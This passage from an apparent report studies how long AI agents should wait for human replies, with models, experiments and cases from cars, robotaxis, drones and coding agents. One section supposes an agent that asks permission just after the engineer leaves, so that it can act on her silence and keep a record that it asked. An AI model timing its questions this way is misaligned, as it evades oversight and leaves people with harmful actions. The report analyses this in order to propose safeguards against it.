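where 1 − G is the chance that the agent is still holding and G′ is the rate at which it parks and pays the parking cost. The cost in hindsight grows at a rate of 1 until t = 1 and then stays constant. To keep the agent's expected cost at R times the cost in hindsight, set the expression equal to R. Since G(0) = 0, the solution is

G(t) = (R − 1)(eᵗ − 1).

The agent must have parked by t = 1, so G(1) = 1, which gives R = e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. In the example, the agent has a 20% chance of parking within one hour and a 48% chance of parking within two, and it always parks within 3.3 hours. If the engineer takes days to reply, the agent loses 15.8 on average instead of 20.

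An example from Lim and Agarwal shows why no rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Suppose reply times are memoryless with a mean of 3.3 hours. Every parking time then has an average cost of 10, so choosing one at random does too. With hindsight, the average cost would be 6.3, so the ratio is 10/6.3, or 1.58.

The random rule limits only the average cost. On a single question, the agent may park just before the answer arrives and incur far more than twice the lowest cost possible in hindsight. The proof also assumes that the reply time doesn't depend on when the agent parks. If the engineer tends to answer as soon as she sees the old server is back to normal, this assumption fails, and in the worst case the best possible guarantee is again a factor of two.

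An agent that knows the shape of the distribution of reply times may not need to randomise. Lim and Agarwal proved that if reply times are memoryless but their mean is unknown, parking after 0.54 × B/s, or 1.8 hours here, keeps the average cost within 1.58 times what it would be with hindsight. If replies are equally likely at any moment up to some unknown limit, parking after about 2.1 hours gives a ratio of 1.62.

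### Using a forecast of the reply time

A calendar or a model trained on past replies might predict how long the engineer will take. A simple rule is to park at once if the forecast is over 3.3 hours and otherwise to hold until she answers. The agent then does as well as if it had known the wait in advance, provided the forecast and the actual wait are both above or both below 3.3 hours. But if the forecast is one hour and she is actually on leave, the agent keeps losing 3 more per hour than if it had parked.

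*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) limits this loss by having the agent follow the forecast only partly. The designer picks a number k between 0 and 1, choosing a lower k the more they trust the forecast. The agent parks after k × B/s if the forecast is long, and after B/(k × s) if it is short. Its total loss is then at most 1 + k times the lowest possible in hindsight when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/k times when it is wrong.

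With k = 0.5, the two parking times are 1.7 and 6.7 hours.

| Forecast | Reply | Agent pays | Hindsight pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 5 + 10 = 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Long | Just after 1.7 hours | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Short | After 2 hours | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Short | After 6.7 hours or more | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 | 3 |

Randomising helps here too. With the same worst-case factor of 3, it lowers the guarantee for a correct forecast from 1.5 to about 1.22.

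Kumar and colleagues also simulated skiers for whom buying cost the same as renting for 100 days and who skied for anything from 1 to 400 days. Even without randomising, the forecast-based rule with k = 0.5 did better on average than the best random rule without a forecast, as long as the standard deviation of the forecast's errors was at most 200 days. The test was fairly easy, because three-quarters of the skiers should have bought at once, so even a rough forecast often fell on the correct side of 100 days. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) considers forecasts that give a range of days and derives a minimum accuracy that such a forecast needs to improve on the worst-case guarantee.

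Even a signal that contains no forecast can help. Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, suppose that exactly one signal arrives during the wait and is equally likely to come at any moment between the start and the end. In the database example, this might be an automatic notice that somebody has opened the ticket. An early signal is more likely if the whole wait is short, so it is a reason to hold for longer. One simple rule, converted to the agent's numbers, is as follows:

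- If the signal comes within 23 minutes, hold until the answer arrives.
- If it comes between 23 and 74 minutes, park at 3.3 hours.
- If it hasn't come after 74 minutes, park then.

On average, this rule's loss is at most 1.49 times the loss achievable with hindsight. The best possible ratio is 1.478 without randomising and 1.438 with it. The rule assumes that the signal is equally likely to come at any time during the wait, though Cardas and colleagues show that small departures from this worsen its performance only slightly. A signal that usually comes just before the reply would need a different rule.

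### Learning the reply times

Worst-case rules protect an agent that knows nothing about the engineer, but they are wasteful once the agent has a record of her replies. The table gives the average cost of holding and parking if her reply times are memoryless.

| Mean reply time | Hold until answered | Park at once | Park after 3.3 hours | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
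| 2 hours | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 hours | 15 | 10 | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| 24 hours | 72 | 10 | 18.0 | 9.3 |

An agent that has learned her mean reply time can choose the option with the lower of the first two costs in each row. The rent-or-buy rule comes close to that cost when she replies quickly, but its cost is almost twice as high when she takes a day. Small errors in the estimate matter little, because they are likely to lead to the wrong choice only if her mean reply time is near 3.3 hours, where all the choices have about the same cost.

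Even an agent that knows the distribution of waits exactly can't match hindsight, because it doesn't know when the next reply will come. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, give an example in which half of the waits last half the break-even time (1.7 hours for the agent) and half last twice the break-even time (6.7 hours). The best policy has an average cost of 10, compared with 7.5 with hindsight. Karlin and colleagues proved that the best fixed parking time for a known distribution never has an average cost more than 1.58 times that of hindsight. The random rule achieves that ratio for any distribution, and its average cost is an average over fixed parking times, so at least one of them must do as well.

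A parked agent leaves its question open, so it sees how long every eventual reply took, including those that came after it parked. An agent that withdraws its question when it falls back learns only that the reply would have come after the deadline.

The agent can even learn from one reply at a time. Karlin and colleagues suggest a rule under which it holds for up to 3.3 hours if the last reply came within that time, and otherwise parks at once. Over a long series of questions, its total loss is at most about three times what it would have been with hindsight. Parking at once loses 10, but the agent does so only after a reply that took more than 3.3 hours, and it would have lost 10 on that earlier question even with hindsight. These extra losses therefore can't exceed the hindsight total.

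With a longer record, the agent can estimate the whole distribution of reply times, which is more useful than a single forecast. Suppose the engineer replies after one hour in 80% of cases and after five hours in the rest. Her average reply time is 1.8 hours, so an agent that used only the average would hold until she answered, at an average cost of 5.4. An agent that knew the distribution would park just after the first hour if she had not replied, at an average cost of 5.0. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) uses a similar example.

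Parking just after the hour is risky if the estimate is slightly off. If the quick replies take 65 minutes, the agent loses 13 instead of about 3 on almost every one of them. Cui and Dinitz therefore add a safety margin to the estimated best time. If parking loses as much as holding for n time steps, the margin is √n steps. If the agent checks for replies every two minutes, n is 100 and the margin is ten steps, or 20 minutes. They also make the agent park soon after nearly all replies are forecast to have come, which limits the loss if the forecast is badly wrong.

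A learned policy can also fail when the engineer's habits change. If she has taken two hours on average to answer, the agent will have learned to hold until she does. If she then goes away for two weeks, it will lose about 1,000 by holding, whereas parking at once would have lost 10. Kim and Fan limit this loss by calculating the best parking time from the estimated distribution and then moving it, if necessary, into the range from k × B/s to B/(k × s). With k = 0.5, the agent parks after 6.7 hours at the latest and loses 30 when she is away. While she keeps her old habits, the limit raises the average loss only from 6.0 to 6.1.

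## What changes if the agent can keep working, or shares its human with other agents?

An agent can do other work while it holds. Suppose the database agent has six hours of other tables to copy, which it must do whatever the engineer says about the old records. If it asks before it starts copying, the first six hours of silence cause no extra delay. With an 80% chance that she has seen the question, and an average reply time of five hours if she has, the best deadline is still 12.1 hours after asking. But the plan is worth 67 if the agent asks first, compared with 51 if it copies first. If it had twenty hours of copying, it should keep the question open for all twenty, because holding causes no delay until the copying is done.

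The agent might also find the answer itself, for example in an old email about which records matter. Wang and colleagues combine both possibilities in one model. Their running example is a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. In each period the agent can search earlier orders for the figure, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, which it withdraws if a search succeeds before she answers.

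### When to search and when to ask

The figure is in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

This falls with each failed search because the failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. The reply rate falls during a silence for the same reason.

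Each period of delay costs w, each search costs c, sending a question costs κ for the interruption, and an answer costs η for the manager's time. (In this model c is therefore the price of a search, not of delay, and q(k) is unrelated to the action risk.) The manager is available in any period with probability a, so a pending question waits 1/a periods on average. A successful search saves that wait and the manager's time. While the question is pending and she is unavailable, an agent with no other work should therefore search if

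q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

This has the same form as the rule for holding, with the chance of success in place of the reply rate. In the paper's example, w and η are 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so a success saves 1 + 2 = 3.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
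| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

The agent should stop after five failures, when the expected saving drops below 0.1.

Theorem 1 covers the whole problem for an agent with no other work. The agent should search until it reaches a certain number of failures, then ask, and then keep searching only while its total failures are below a second limit, which may be higher or lower than the first. In the example, the second limit is five whatever the penalty κ for an interruption, but the first depends on κ. The agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A search made before asking may make the interruption unnecessary, but a search made afterwards can't undo it. With κ at 60, the agent therefore searches six times before asking and never afterwards.

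### Why more work can lead to earlier questions

Theorem 2 shows that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. To keep the comparison simple, Wang and colleagues assume that a single search settles whether the records contain the figure. With w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and a = p = 0.5, the expected costs are as follows.

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if she is unavailable |
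|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching. If it has a unit of work left, searching delays that work, but the agent can do the work while it waits for the manager to answer. In the example, the extra unit therefore makes it best to ask at once whenever p is between 0.42 and 0.525.

The change also takes more of the manager's time. An agent that searches first needs her only if the search fails, which is half the time. An agent that asks at once gets an answer immediately in half of all cases, and in half of the rest its search fails and it has to wait for her. The chance that she has to answer therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while total cost falls by about 1%, so the change is worthwhile only if η measures her time correctly.

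Asking at once is best here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If the software made it stop searching once it had asked, the agent would search first, at a cost of 3.60. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's time. Beyond this simple case, when the agent could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

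### Several agents and one person

Anthropic employees have built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents, according to an internal study that Wang and colleagues cite. *Calm Agent* (2026), on designing agents for people who pay attention only now and then, notes that requests can each be reasonable and still arrive together. It recommends leaving questions that can wait where the user can find them and using stronger signals for urgent ones, but it treats coordination across tasks as unsolved.

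Scoring each question separately doesn't always give the best order for answering them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a person is always available but can answer only one question per period. Task A is urgent, and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't in the records. With only these two tasks, she should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for C. No score computed from each task alone can give both orders. However, in nearly 4,000 random cases with three tasks, adding the third changed the best decision in this way in only 0.8%.

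Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which calculates how much higher the expected cost of each pair of tasks is when they share the person than when each has a person to itself. Suppose she is available half the time, and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period can do nothing until she answers. The less urgent one goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds 2 to the expected cost. The policy adds up these increases to estimate the future cost of each possible plan, then chooses the plan with the lowest cost.

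They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. The cases varied in how much other work the agents had, how often the person was available, how likely a search was to succeed and what it cost. The cases were small enough that they could also compute the best possible policy.

| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Worst case | Mean saving from pairwise coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
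| Pairwise coordination | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Each agent optimizes as if it had the person to itself | 1.2% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

The savings of 18 to 31% are relative to simple rules. Most of that improvement comes from weighing searches against questions properly for each agent, since a policy that does this but ignores the other agents is within 1.2% of the optimum on average. Taking account of the other agents matters more as their number grows, and in simulations it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. It can do worse than ignoring them if the estimates are wrong, as happened by a slight margin when the policies underestimated the person's availability by 0.2.

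In a further study, a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, did the purchasing work. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that met a delivery limit it didn't know. A search gave it six documents, which included the real limit only if the search had succeeded. The other documents were decoys, such as drafts and superseded versions. A script played the manager. Wang and colleagues ran ten sets of four tasks under each policy in each of four settings. Pairwise coordination had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one.

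The largest gain over agents that ignored each other was 11%, when the manager was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of success and would save one agent 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so its expected benefit was 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08. This was less than the cost, so no agent searched for its own benefit alone. But if another agent was waiting for the same manager, a success also saved that agent four periods, which raised the expected benefit to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 and made the search worthwhile.

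The 11% is an average over ten sets with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted. The language model made no mistakes in the 640 tasks, and the policies, rather than the language model, decided when to ask. The study therefore shows that the policies can work with agents that have to read documents, though Wang and colleagues made up the documents for the test. It doesn't show what happens when an agent mistakes a draft for the real limit.

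The model also assumes that people's answers are always correct and that every task continues until the agent has the information, so an agent can't fall back or act on a guess. The model therefore determines how an agent should spend the wait, but not when it should give up. Adding a fallback would change the rule for searching. If the database engineer took 30 hours on average to answer, waiting for her would lose 120, and the rule would count a successful search as saving all of it. But the agent would fall back instead of waiting that long, so finding the answer is worth only the answer gain of 76.

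Wang and colleagues add that real people often check in for a while and answer several questions, whereas the person in their model is available at random and answers one question at a time.

### When waiting makes the queue longer

So far the agent has taken the reply rate as given. If many agents share one engineer, the rate depends partly on how long they are willing to wait. Mandelbaum and Shimkin model this for telephone callers, each of whom compares her cost–benefit ratio with the hazard rate of being answered. When more callers stay on the line, the queue gets longer and the hazard rate falls, so fewer callers find it worthwhile to stay. In equilibrium, the callers who stay are exactly those for whom staying is worthwhile at the resulting hazard rate.

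Suppose the engineer takes an hour on average to answer a question, and agents send her one question an hour on average. An agent that finds her busy can wait its turn or fall back. Her answer is worth 100 more than falling back, and the agents' delay costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per hour, so their cost–benefit ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If agents with a ratio below θ wait, they join the queue at a rate of θ per hour. The reply rate for a waiting agent is the engineer's working rate minus this joining rate, or 1 − θ. The threshold has to equal the reply rate, so θ = 1 − θ and half the agents wait.

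An agent can't find this answer from a log of past replies, because the log shows the reply rate under the policy the agents were using at the time, which may not be the rate under the policy they are about to adopt. If no agents had been waiting, one that did would get the human's attention after an hour on average. At that rate, every agent would conclude that it should wait. If they all did, questions would arrive as fast as the human could answer them, and the queue would grow without limit.

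The equilibrium isn't the best outcome for the agents as a group.

| Agents that wait when she is busy | Chance of finding her free | Mean wait for those that wait | Total gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 50 |
| Delay cost below 31 | 41% | 1.4 hours | 55 |
| Delay cost below 50 (equilibrium) | 33% | 2 hours | 50 |

In equilibrium, the agents together gain no more than if none of them ever waited. Each waiting agent benefits, but it also keeps the engineer busy, so others are less likely to find her free. Their total gain is highest when only agents with a delay cost below about 31 wait. Agents wouldn't keep to that limit on their own, because one with a delay cost of 40 would expect to lose 58 by waiting and gain 100, so it would join the queue. A central controller can prevent this by charging for the engineer's time, as the pairwise prices do.

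Mandelbaum and Shimkin also computed what happens when some callers' requests get lost. In their example, when service was faster, more callers stayed at first, but those who stayed gave up sooner because a long silence was stronger evidence that their request had been lost. When lost requests were rarer, callers who stayed waited longer, but the share who hung up immediately hardly changed.

The model assumes that callers already know how long waits are, and it leaves out people who hang up and try again later, as agents could easily do. Mandelbaum and Shimkin called for tests of the theory in the laboratory or in real systems. Zohar and colleagues later studied a bank's telephone centre and found that experienced callers were more patient at times of day when waits were longer. This supports part of the theory, but it doesn't show that callers' patience and the waits had settled into the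 equilibrium the model predicts.

### People who know the deadline

The reply rate can also depend on the policy when there is only one agent, if the person knows how long it will wait. Suppose the database agent tells the engineer when it will fall back. If this creates a 50% chance that she replies just before the deadline when she has seen the question but not yet answered it, the best deadline drops from 12.1 hours to about 6.4, and the plan's value rises from 51 to 56. But she might instead treat the deadline as the time when her answer is due. If she always replied at the last moment, the plan's value with a 12.1-hour deadline would be only 32.

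The company's log would then be misleading in another way. It would show the highest reply rate just before the deadline, but this wouldn't be a reason to wait longer, because the late replies would come later too if the agent extended its deadline.

Experiments show that deadlines affect when people respond. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014) reports a trial with 1,500 referees at an economics journal. Referees took substantially less time when given four weeks instead of six. A $100 reward for finishing within four weeks made them faster still, especially in the week before the deadline.

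Deadlines can also affect whether people respond at all. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand and offered to give $10 to charity if they completed a five-minute survey. One group had a week to respond, another had a month, and the third had no deadline. The one-month group responded least and the group with no deadline responded most. Almost half of all responses arrived in the first three days, but very few people with a month to respond did so promptly. Knowles and colleagues think the longer deadline made people feel they could put the survey off, and that some then forgot about it.

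Other studies they review disagree about the effect of having no deadline. When Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to return a questionnaire, 60% did so with a five-day deadline, 42% with three weeks and 25% with no deadline. A Danish study of charitable donations found no effect of deadline length, because people mostly gave promptly or not at all. In an experiment by Taubinsky, reminders raised completion by 31 percentage points with a 21-day deadline and by 15 points with a two-day one.

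These experiments involve optional tasks over days or weeks, so we can't infer from them how an engineer would respond to an agent with a two-hour limit. But they suggest that a short announced deadline is better than a long one, and that a company should collect separate logs for each deadline it tries.

### Asking when nobody is there

If silence lets the agent do what it asked about, the agent may gain from asking when nobody will answer. An agent with the same values as the engineer has no reason to do this, as long as it trusts her judgement, because her answer is then never worth less than its own best choice. But suppose an agent has other goals, and scores 100 for a completed deletion, right or wrong, and 20 for a partial result, minus 4 for each hour of delay. The action risk is 50%, so the engineer would refuse half of its requests. During working hours she replies at a rate of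 1 per hour, and the agent stops waiting after one hour.

| What the agent does after an hour of silence | Expected score if it asks at 16:00 | Expected score if it asks at 18:00, when she has left |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 72 | 96 |
| Fall back | 43 | 16 |

If the agent goes ahead with the deletion when she doesn't answer, it does best by asking just after she has gone home. The company then gets a deletion worth −1450 and a record showing that the agent asked first. If developers train the agent on such a score, training could reinforce late questions because they more often end in a completed task, even if the agent never plans this. An overconfident agent with sound goals could also prefer her to be away, if it expects her to refuse good deletions by mistake.

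The evidence for the three effects is uneven. There are experiments on deadlines and indirect evidence that callers adapt to queues, but the argument about bad timing rests on calculations like the one above. The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't test that argument, because their agents never act on silence.

The simplest remedy, shown in the second row of the table, is to allow only the fallback when the engineer doesn't answer. The agent then does better by asking while she is at work. This works only if a control outside the agent blocks the deletion until she approves it, because otherwise the agent could do better still by deleting without asking. The rule also has the disadvantages of any ban on proceeding, which are greatest when inaction does serious harm.

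If a company wants to allow some actions after a silence, it can count only the hours when the engineer is working. A one-hour limit on a question sent at 18:00 on Tuesday would then expire at 10:00 on Wednesday. The chance of a refusal would be the same as during the day, but the agent would wait fifteen hours longer, and its expected score would fall from 96 to 12.

Even a safe default can reward bad timing if the fallback is much less work than the task. An agent whose score drops the more work it does might ask at night so that it can hand in a partial result and stop. A parked fallback removes most of that advantage, because the question stays open and the agent has to finish the job if the engineer says yes in the morning. The company can also compare when an agent's questions arise with when the agent sends them. If the agent often finds a problem at 15:00 but doesn't ask about it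 until 18:00, somebody should look into why.

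## How long do vehicles and AI agents wait in practice?

The database agent can wait for hours because little happens in the meantime. A car that needs its driver may be moving at 130 km/h, so it has to make the same choice within seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the waiting rule for cars with automated lane keeping, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver does not have to drive but must be ready to take over at the car's request.

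### A driver who does not respond

After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it mustn't stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. The request is a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the car has to strengthen it within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car falls back by stopping with its hazard lights on. The regulation calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the car may not normally begin it until ten seconds after the request.

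The regulation therefore sets a minimum wait of ten seconds but no maximum. Some of its other time limits are fixed numbers, and others depend on conditions that the car has to observe.

| Situation | What the car must or may do | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| The driver hasn't responded | Strengthen the warning within 4 seconds | Clock |
| The driver still hasn't responded | Begin to stop, after 10 seconds at the earliest | Clock, as a minimum only |
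| The car or the system has a severe failure | May begin to stop immediately | State |
| The car is approaching a known limit, such as its exit | Ask early enough to be able to stop before it | State |
| The driver seems unavailable | Warn at once, and ask within 15 seconds | State, then clock |
| A collision is imminent | Brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver | State |

For a known limit, the car calculates when to request help by working backwards from where it must be stationary. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car therefore has to request help at least 524 metres before the exit, or about 200 metres at 60 km/h.

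The car also has to estimate the reply rate before it needs to ask for help. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car asks the driver to take over. It also switches off any entertainment on its own screens when it makes a request, which should bring a faster reply.

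In the worst case, these checks leave a long gap. If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after showing signs of being awake, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn him for 15 seconds and wait another ten after asking him to drive. Braking takes nine more. Even if the car starts braking as soon as it is allowed to, it will have travelled just over two kilometres with nobody available to take over.

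How long the car should wait depends on where it can stop and how dangerous it is to keep going. Suppose that 95% of drivers are alert and respond after a memoryless delay averaging three seconds, that the others never respond, and that a takeover carries no risk. If stopping in a traffic lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash and each further second of driving has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the cut-off reply rate is 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01 per second. The table also covers cases where a hard shoulder makes stopping ten times safer or heavy rain makes driving on ten times more dangerous.

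| Where the car can stop | Weather | Cut-off reply rate per second | Best time to begin stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lane | Good | 0.01 | 19 seconds |
| Hard shoulder | Good | 0.1 | 11 seconds |
| Traffic lane | Heavy rain | 0.1 | 11 seconds |
| Hard shoulder | Heavy rain | 1 | At once |

In the first three cases, a manufacturer can follow the model and still comply.

In the fourth it can't, unless the car has a severe failure, but the car can reduce the risk of driving on by slowing down during the ten seconds. The regulation also requires a better fallback at higher speeds, where a bad one would do the most harm. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while coming to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

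The driver can still respond late by taking over at any moment before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the system switches itself off. The driver can continue the journey manually but has to restart the engine before using the system again.

The risks and reply times in this example are invented. To judge the ten-second minimum, a regulator would need to know how many drivers respond within ten seconds and how often other vehicles hit the cars that stop. The regulation requires a recorder that captures the interactions between the system and the driver, so manufacturers could estimate how many drivers respond in time, just as the company estimates its engineer's reply rate.

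### The rules adopted in 2026

Later changes to Regulation 157 have mostly concerned other matters. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a supplement on restarting the engine and on where cars may change lanes (*UN R157*, 2025). It also describes a further proposal that would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a new and broader regulation (*UN R157*, 2026).

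A UN forum adopted that broader regulation in June 2026. The regulation, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is part of the first global framework for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

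Guidance proposed for the new rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, takes a similar approach to stopping. The rules set when a car has to reach a safer condition, but not how. Under the guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and how it does so is expected to vary with the situation and the car's capabilities. This allows for the deadlines in the table above, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the manufacturer's evidence that its choice is a good one.

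Many driverless cars have nobody on board who could take over, so they send requests for help to someone elsewhere. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers cases where a car keeps doing all of the driving but needs support with a tactical decision, and calls this a developing area.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis use help of this kind. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some replies came late, which added to the congestion.

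*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. We can't tell from the videos which of those cars were waiting for a reply. Any car that was waiting blocked a lane while it held, whereas an office agent can pause without doing harm.

The power cut both slowed replies and made delay more harmful. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets ten, so a car gets a reply in about half a minute. If a power cut raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. The streets are also jammed, so a stopped car holds up more people for each minute it blocks a lane. If each minute of delay does five times as much harm, the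 longest wait worth accepting might fall from ten minutes to two.

A car that asks for help because a traffic light is dark should expect a slow reply from the start, since the dark light is also evidence that many other cars are asking. Reply times from normal days would have misled the cars here, because a wait of only half a minute is a good reason to hold.

The value of an answer can also fall. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free one before another could move. Permission to cross doesn't help a car that is boxed in. The Center suggested that this is hard to manage if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Agents that share an engineer and ignore one another have the same weakness. In the example with 300 cars waiting, removing one request from the front of the queue shortens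 every other car's wait by three seconds, saving 15 minutes in total.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. In this report's terms, it moved the whole fleet from holding to falling back. A parked car is also waiting, but it does much less harm than one waiting in a traffic lane.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

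With the new information, a car should need to ask less often, which shortens the queue for the others. Whether this is safe depends on how often a confirmation check used to prevent a mistake. Without checks, 7,000 crossings would produce fewer than one mistake on average if one in 10,000 went wrong, but 70 if one in 100 did. Waymo's account explains the failure but doesn't give this rate, the number of requests or the length of the waits, so it doesn't show how well the remedy works.

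### Drones that lose their signal

A drone that loses its control link can't send a question or receive an answer. European Union design rules from 2019 require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people. The rules specify this result but let the designer decide how long the drone should wait.

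Many consumer drones, including those made by DJI, can be set to return to their take-off point, hover or land when they have lost the signal for a few seconds. Landing is a poor fallback over water, and returning is a poor one if a building is in the way. Hovering is useful if the interruption is likely to be short, but the battery limits how long the drone can hover.

Suppose a drone that flies at 10 metres per second has eight minutes of battery left, and its owner wants it home with two minutes in reserve. If it is two kilometres away, the return takes three minutes and 20 seconds, so it can hover for at most two minutes and 40 seconds. At three kilometres it can hover for one minute. If a headwind halves its speed, a drone two kilometres away needs six minutes and 40 seconds to get back and should already have left. A fixed timeout would be too long in some of these cases and needlessly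 short in others.

Returning also has an advantage over hovering because it can raise the reply rate. If a hill is blocking the signal, a hovering drone may never regain it, but one that climbs and flies home probably will, and the pilot can then take control again. The return is therefore a reversible fallback like the ones considered earlier, but unlike them it also makes an answer more likely. Finding out which setting works best would require counting link losses as well as crashes under each one, since crashes alone don't show how often a setting worked.

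### Coding agents that time out

Waiting usually does little damage when a coding agent needs help, yet designers of coding agents disagree more than car designers about what should happen when nobody answers. The table compares Claude Code, whose 60-second timeout is now optional, with two programs that handle unanswered requests differently.

| Program | What it does if nobody answers | When this is a good rule |
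|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unless the user chooses a timeout | Waits | The user will come back, and delay does little harm |
| Claude Code with the timeout | Continues on its own judgement | The user is away for a long time, and mistakes are easy to undo |
| The sample program in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* | Asks again, then treats silence as a refusal | Doing nothing is safe |
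| *Research-Native by Construction* | Saves its work, then waits without a limit | The user will come back, and the saved work will still be useful |

A timeout of about a minute can be a good one if users either answer quickly or never return. Suppose the user is equally likely to be at the screen or gone for good, and takes 15 seconds on average to answer if present. With the values from the database example, where an answer is worth up to 19 hours of delay, the formula for possible permanent absence gives a deadline of only 126 seconds, because a user at the screen would almost certainly have replied by then.

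But a user who has left the screen has usually gone to lunch or a meeting. If absent users take an hour on average to return and answer, the reply rate falls during the first few minutes from about 120 per hour towards 1 per hour. It stays well above the cut-off of 0.053, so the agent should wait for the answer. An agent with a short timeout acts as if the user will never return.

Proceeding after a timeout also makes sense only if the action risk is low or the user can undo the result. This may be true of a question about the colour of a button but not of one about a database, so a single timeout may not suit both.

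Comparing the rules requires the distribution of reply times, the work lost to waiting, and the share of unanswered questions on which the agent chose wrongly. None of the user reports about these programs includes these figures. The companies that run the programs are in the best position to collect them.

### What developers tell their models

Two AI companies have published general guidance on when their models should pause. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that stopping for human input can take a lot of time during long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to ask someone, or making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. It also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then.

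This guidance roughly matches the optimal stopping models. Useful work during the wait reduces the loss from delay, a reversible choice reduces the harm from a mistake, and a destructive action makes an answer more valuable. But the guidance covers whether to pause and sets no general limit on how long. Claude still has to estimate how likely a reply is, and may have very little information about that when it has just started a task.

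Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should agree on a "scope of autonomy" with the user before it does long work with little supervision. The scope sets which goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. It must also include a shutdown timer, which is a time or event after which the model must stop all activity unless somebody renews its permission.

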